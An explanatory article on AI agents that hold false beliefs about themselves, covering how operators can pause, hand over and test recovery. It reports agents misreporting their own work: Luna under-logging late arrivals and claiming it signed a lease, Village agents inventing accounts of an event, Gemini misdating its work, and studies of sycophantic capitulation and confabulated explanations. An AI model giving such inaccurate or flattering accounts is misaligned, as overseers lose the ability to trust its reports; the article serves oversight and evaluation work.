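In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had become the first AI boss it knew of to fire a human employee. Luna had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. It then lost track of the handbook and kept forgiving the employee's lateness, and it had to be reminded of the rules before it fired the employee.

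The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that people at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a staff member told Luna the employee had already had warnings, and that Luna agreed to dismissal after further prompting. People at Andon Labs, which legally employs the shop's workers, reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

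Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) quotes Andon Labs acknowledging that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Pirate Wires also visited the shop, where another employee confirmed the firing. The details of the prompting come from Andon Labs, but the company had little reason to invent them, since they make its announcement less impressive. The Next Web reports that the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star reports that it was Claude Opus 4.8.

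Luna acted as though it had no attendance policy, so reminding it of the policy was a reasonable correction. But asking whether someone is "really the right fit" suggests that the answer is no, and people kept prompting Luna after it had recommended something milder. The company's later review was a weak check because its own staff had steered the recommendation. The staff could have given Luna the handbook and the attendance record and asked what it recommended, or made the decision themselves.

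They would have needed an attendance record that didn't come from Luna. Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. The figure is second-hand, and the summary gets the year the shop opened wrong. If the figure is right, anyone relying on Luna's log would have missed 11 late arrivals.

Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and said the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision. This is some evidence about how they would judge the employee, but Luna's main problem was forgetting the policy. As reported, the replays don't show whether another model would have remembered it after months of running a shop.

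### What the person needs

The software should first stop any outside action that depends on the disputed belief. Stopping everything can cause new problems. In June 2026, two doctors tried to buy something at Andon Market while Luna was offline, but the employee there wasn't authorized to take their money. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails to get two mugs. If an agent does urgent work, someone needs permission to do that work while the agent is paused.

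The person should receive the unaltered action log, along with copies of the agent's notes and context window as they were when it stopped. It's best to make these copies before restarting anything, because a restart may fix the agent's computer but erase evidence of what went wrong. An agent that keeps running may also rewrite its notes, as Gemini 3 did.

One named person should receive the handover and have the power to pause the agent as well as advise it. The help desk answered Gemini in July 2025, but the answer had no effect while Gemini left it ignored in an inbox. The named person also needs to check the facts before deciding, because people can misdiagnose these problems too, as Village staff did with the Environment Matrix spreadsheet.

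The affected agent shouldn't write the summary. The day after the Village's public event in June 2025, staff asked four agents to describe how they had organised it, and three made up much of their accounts. Claude Opus 4's was accurate, but a person reading only the four summaries would have had trouble knowing which to trust. Gemini also wrote in its account of the shop competition that it had rushed to list its T-shirt with a day left, when it had actually uploaded the design with five days left.

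A person, or a different model working from the log, should write the summary rather than the agent. The agent's explanation is still worth attaching, marked as unchecked, because part of it may be true. Gemini was wrong about most of the bugs it described, but the fault affecting its terminal was real.

Finally, the person should decide what the agent may do when it restarts and what would allow it to do more. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile page that includes the agent's own account of its history, may contain an example. Gemini writes that after four of its proposed changes to a shared code project failed in a row, the project's leaders required it to review its work with another agent, Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini is not a reliable source on its own failures, and nothing else confirms this one. But letting an agent prepare work for someone else to approve is a sensible step between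 stopping it completely and letting it work freely again.

For an agent that wrongly believes it emailed a supplier, the whole handover could be quite short:

> The agent says it emailed the supplier on 3 March. The log shows one failed attempt at 14:12, and the sent-mail folder has no message to the supplier from that day. The agent has since told the office manager that the supplier is slow to reply. We have paused its emails and purchases and saved copies of its log, notes and context window. We have attached its explanation but have not checked it. The purchasing manager needs to decide by 5 pm whether to contact the supplier directly. Until the purchasing manager lifts the restriction, the agent may draft emails but not send them.

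### Delay, false alarms and tired reviewers

Handing a decision to a person takes time even when the agent is right. The documented cases are limited evidence of how well people would review agents as a routine job. Staff at the Village and Andon Labs were running experiments and had unusual reasons to pay attention, whereas an ordinary manager might have to handle dozens of alerts between other tasks.

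False alarms can add up quickly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 checkable claims about itself in a day, and five are false. A checking program catches four of the false claims and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones, or about 20. The reviewer gets about 24 alerts, only four of them real. At five minutes each, the alerts take about two hours to review, and a reviewer who has just dismissed several false alarms may well dismiss the next real one.

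Whether it's worth holding an action for review depends on how alert the reviewer is. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *d* the chance that the reviewer recognises a real error, *L* the loss the review would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review and the delay. Holding the action is worthwhile on average if

p × d × L > c

In the example, *p* is 4/24, or about 17%. If a mistake would cost $300 and an alert reviewer recognises 80% of real errors, each review prevents an average loss of $40. If the reviewer is tired and recognises only 20%, this falls to $10. A $15 review would therefore be worthwhile with the alert reviewer but not with the tired one.

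Operators can reduce the reviewer's load by sending on only the claims that affect payments, outside messages or deletions. If a tenth of the claims are of this kind, and they are wrong as often as the rest, the reviewer would get two or three alerts a day instead of 24. The software could answer the other alerts with an automatic correction that points to the log. Some errors would get through, but the reviewer would have more time for the more serious ones.

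Rehearsing the handoff also helps. AWS recommends setting targets for recovery times and deliberately causing failures every quarter, outside the live system, to see whether recovery works. Operators could rehearse recovery from false self-beliefs by planting a false line, such as "emailed the supplier", in a test agent's notes. They could then time how long the right person takes to get the log and stop the next order.

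## Checking that the agent has recovered

After a reset, a rollback, a correction or a handover, someone has to decide whether the agent can go back to normal work. Checking whether it still makes the false claim is easiest, but an agent can replace one false claim with another. Claudius stopped saying it was human but explained the episode with an invented meeting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped claiming it had an adversary and blamed bugs instead.

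### Four tests

A recovered agent should pass all four of these tests:

1. It has stopped making the false claim and taking actions that depend on it.
2. What it now says about itself matches the action log and other outside records.
3. It does its work as well as it did before the error.
4. All of this still holds after it next summarises its memory or starts a new session.

Suppose an operator tells an agent that it never emailed the supplier, and the agent agrees. It has passed the first test, but it could still fail the others:

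| What the agent does next | 1. Claim stopped | 2. Matches records | 3. Work back to normal | 4. Holds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames a server failure, though the log shows a mistyped address, then sends the email | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Describes the failed email correctly but never sends a new one | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sends the email, but a week later an old note leads it to date the email 3 March again | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

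The first test is weak partly because models tend to agree with people. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers, then put explicit social pressure on them to change their minds. The median rate of giving in across 13 models was 91.4%. A reply like "You're right, I never sent it" may therefore be very weak evidence that the agent has recovered. It's more informative to give a copy of the agent a small job where the belief would affect the result, such as listing the suppliers it still has to contact.

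An agent can also pass the second test and still have done the job wrong, so the third test has to check the finished work. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, for example by choosing meals and venues for a week. Agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 attempts finished, and in 393 of those the grid contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set. An agent that said "I've set Tuesday's venue" would have matched its log even though the venue was wrong.

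An error can be noticed without being repaired, which is another reason to look beyond what agents say. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a full reading of 95 failed runs. Something flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the faulty state that the error had produced. The sample contains only failures, so it would miss runs in which an agent fixed its mistake and went on to succeed.

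The fourth test matters because agents lose correct information too, as Luna did when it forgot the attendance policy it had written for Andon Market.

### Luna's tea and Luna's lease

Luna's case also shows why the second test needs up-to-date records. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* relays an April 2026 NBC News report that Luna wrongly told a reporter the shop sold tea. Luna also claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the law required a human notary. Axel Backlund told ABC News that he and his co-founder had signed it, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. The signature on the lease would settle that claim for good.

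The claim about tea is harder to check because it may have become true. A few weeks later, Luna told Sherwood News that the shop stocked tea, that tea was selling in larger numbers than its tungsten cubes, and that the profit margin was often 30% to 40%. Either the shop had started selling tea, or Luna had repeated its old mistake and added figures. Anyone checking would need the stock list for that week, because a list from early April could make a true statement look like a relapse.

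In the same interview, Luna admitted that its voice agent, Wren, had sometimes promised to call customers back, although Luna can't make outgoing calls. The interviewer pointed out that he was still waiting for such a call. Luna apologised and said it should have made this limitation clear when it briefed Wren.

That explanation sounds sensible, and an operator could check most of it. The list of tools would show whether Luna can place calls, and the briefing would show whether the warning was missing. But to find out whether the missing warning caused the promise, someone would have to replay the call with the warning added to the briefing and see whether Wren still promised to ring back.

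An operator should run the tests through every channel the agent uses, because a correction in the text model's notes may never reach a separate speech model. NBC News reported that Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite for speech. On the phone to Sherwood News, Luna said, "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic." If the speech model hadn't changed since April, a Google model produced that sentence. It might still be a fair description of the agent as a whole, since Claude did the text-based reasoning.

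### Why asking "why?" can produce another invention

Asking an agent why it believed something is much easier than replaying what happened, but the model produces its answer with a new computation, reading the question and whatever history remains and then writing a reply that fits. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation isn't guaranteed to use the information behind the original decision. The model could work backwards from the decision to a plausible reason.

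*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later the user asks what the number was, and the model says 7. Suppose we play the game many times with the random variation in the model's output switched off, so that every copy is in the same state when the final question arrives. If we switch the variation back on for the last answer, one copy may say 7 and another 3. The copies can't have chosen different numbers earlier, because they were identical until they answered. A confident report of an earlier choice is therefore poor evidence that the choice took place, though the game doesn't prove that models never settle on anything in advance, and Shkolnikov doesn't claim that it does.

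An agent may also be wrong about why it believed something. If its summary dropped the word "probably" from "the email probably went", the agent may have no record of the word or of dropping it. When an operator asks why it thought it had sent the email, it might say that it saw a confirmation screen.

In some experiments, researchers know what caused a model's odd output and can compare the true cause with the model's explanation. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open-weight models simple factual questions. Each time a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an odd word such as "scarf", and the model continued from there. Every model's next words became less predictable after the swaps, so the change registered internally. Yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been substituted. When models did offer a cause, they usually blamed a typo, a joke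 of their own or a mistake in the user's question. For example, one model found "Rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week, apologised and said it had meant to say "That's all!"

The test was harsh, because the software kept replacing words while the models tried to comment. One model wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern", since it couldn't write the missing word. The models also had at most about 72 billion parameters, so the rate for the best current models might be higher. The invented causes are more informative than the low rate, because the models didn't need to give a cause.

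A question that assumes something false can also lead a model to make something up. In another part of Wu's study, the experimenter calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected, and asked them to explain why it was better. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement between 4% and 33% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false claim about its earlier choice in 1.5% of cases when it had explained that choice, but in 51.7% when it had given only the choice. Three other models also became significantly easier to mislead when they had given no reasoning, while six objected almost every time either way. This is a concern after a memory reset or a summary, which may leave an agent with its conclusions but not its reasons. An operator who asks such an agent "Why did you skip the supplier?" may get a detailed explanation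 even if the agent never skipped the supplier.

People make the same mistake. Wu had 50 people choose between AI-written answers, then secretly showed them one they had turned down when asking them to justify their choice. They missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised the answer they had turned down.

### What models can report accurately

Models aren't always guessing about themselves, though. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study at Anthropic, provides the best-known evidence. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern that a model produces for a concept, such as "dust", and added that pattern while the model was answering an unrelated prompt. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model noticed one. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and then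 name the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is hard to explain as guessing. But it missed most injections even though the prompt had told it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested it had noticed an injection. Opus 4.1 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better. In the baseline set-up of *Latent Introspection* (2026), however, the tested model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not there had been an injection.

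In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind, replaced its answer with "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activations, it said it had meant the word and made up a reason. So the model was checking something internal when it judged whether the word was its own, but the reason it gave had nothing to do with the true cause, which was the added pattern.

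Models can more accurately describe preferences they have learned. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated priorities, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet when choosing a flat. The models could then report these priorities accurately. Because the priorities were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from general knowledge about what people want in a flat. Further training made the reports more accurate, including for decisions the models hadn't been trained to make.

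Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do next. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

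gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.30, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. But about 6% to 15% of the models' own explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had let a car continue because it preferred not to intervene, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

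The evidence on whether models' self-reports are accurate is mixed, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one study it describes, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. It may eventually be possible to tell good self-reports from bad ones by looking inside the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that models with accurate self-reports used more similar internal processing for deciding and for reporting, though only in a narrow setting.

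None of these studies tested an agent's explanation of something it had done a week earlier in a session it could no longer read. That is harder to explain because whatever caused the mistake may be gone. An agent's explanation is still useful for deciding where to look, but it shouldn't count as a sign of recovery until someone has checked it.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes testing a suspected cause in the agent's history by saving the agent's state partway through the task, changing only that part of the history, and letting the agent continue. To test whether the missing "probably" caused the error, the operator would put the word back in one copy's notes and leave another copy unchanged. If both copies still claim to have sent the email, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

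This works only if the saved state is accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a fixed program in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. When tools failed 20% of the time, the restored copies departed from the original run in 20 of 24 cases, although all the copies agreed with one another. The saved state had left out the position of the random-number generator, and the differences disappeared once the researchers saved it too. Agreement between copies therefore doesn't show that the saved state is accurate, so an operator should also compare an unedited copy with the original run.

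### A fair comparison of the four responses

Saved states would also allow a fair test of whether a reset, a rollback, a correction or a person works best. Incident reports can't provide one, because operators choose the response to suit the problem. If they send only the worst cases to a person, handing over will look ineffective however good the person is. A fair test could work like this:

1. Plant the same false belief in the same places in many working agents. For example, the researchers could put "I emailed the supplier" in the recent messages, the summary and the notes.
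2. Check that each agent acts on the belief, then save its state.
3. Make copies and have software assign each one at random to one of the four responses, or to a neutral message that says nothing about the error.
4. Let every copy work for the same number of steps and score it on the first three tests.
5. Score it again after its next summary and after a new session.

The neutral message is there because some agents recover unaided, and because an interruption might help regardless of what it says.

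The scorers shouldn't know which response a copy received. A transcript that contains a correction message would reveal this, so one solution is to show scorers only what the agent said and did after the response, along with the log and the state of the outside systems. A program can score the parts that have a definite answer, such as whether the supplier has now received an email.

The simulated outside world also has to keep the effects of the agent's actions when the agent is rolled back. If restoring the agent also erased the orders it had placed, rollback would look much safer than it is. Several people should take part in the handovers, or the test will mostly measure one person's skill.

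A planted belief may be easier to remove than one an agent has built up over weeks. The researchers should therefore also include some naturally occurring errors, even though these will be less uniform.

### How many runs it would take

Suppose the true relapse rate is 30% after one response and 10% after another. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a difference that exists. With two relapse rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄, the number of runs needed for each response is

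n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is 0.2, so

n = [1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548]² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 61.6

That rounds up to 62 runs per response, or 248 for all four. Comparing every response with every other makes six comparisons, which increases the risk that at least one will show a difference by chance. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the six raises the requirement to about 96 runs per response. Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. Telling 30% from 20% takes about 294 runs per response, even for a single comparison.

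These numbers hold only if the runs are independent. If we ran sixty-two copies of one agent with one false belief, we would learn mostly about that belief, so the runs should cover many tasks and many beliefs.

Relapse rates also count only agents that recovered at first, so judging a response by its relapse rate alone could be misleading. Suppose one response gets 90% of agents working properly and 30% of those relapse, which leaves 63% of all agents still working. Another gets only 40% working and 10% of those relapse, which leaves 36%. The second has the lower relapse rate, but most operators would want the first. The main result should therefore be the share of all runs that pass the fourth test.

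### The closest published tests

Nobody seems to have published a test that gives working agents the same false belief about themselves and compares all four responses. Pakhomov and colleagues come closest. They took 319 saved states in which an agent had entered a wrong value in its grid, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each one with four versions of the history. That made 2,552 runs, in randomised order, and the researchers scored them by comparing the grid with the correct values:

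| History the model read | Remaining values it got right |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Rewritten so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a neutral note | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the error and giving the correct value | 66% |

The truthful note, which is much like a correction message with evidence, clearly helped. The rewritten history shows a risk of tidying an agent's memory. It contained the same correct value as the note, but the grid still held the wrong one, and the models did worse than with no edit.

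A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers saved the state of agents just after they had changed a database, then varied both the confirmation message and whether the change had really happened. When it hadn't happened, agents told that it had succeeded completed the task 28% of the time, compared with 45% for agents told that it had failed. When it had happened, the rates were 49% and 38%. Operators who edit an agent's notes therefore need to make sure the notes describe the current state of the world, including any unrepaired damage.

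The study has more than enough runs, but it only partly answers the question. The errors were wrong values, and none concerned what the agent was or could do. In the grid experiment, both models inherited another model's history. Most runs, especially those with the rewritten history, also used all 24 allowed steps, so some of the gap may come from running out of steps. The study included no rollback, no person and no follow-up in a later session.

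Two smaller studies cover some of what is missing. Wang and colleagues measured relapse, but not for false beliefs about the agent itself. Dixit and colleagues studied a closer case, an agent that was wrong about its own assignment. They tried wiping its notes, giving it facts extracted by a program, and making it fill in a form with the failed step, its cause and a new plan. The agent solved two of the 16 household tasks with the form, two with its notes wiped and three with the extracted facts, but a difference of one task could easily be luck.
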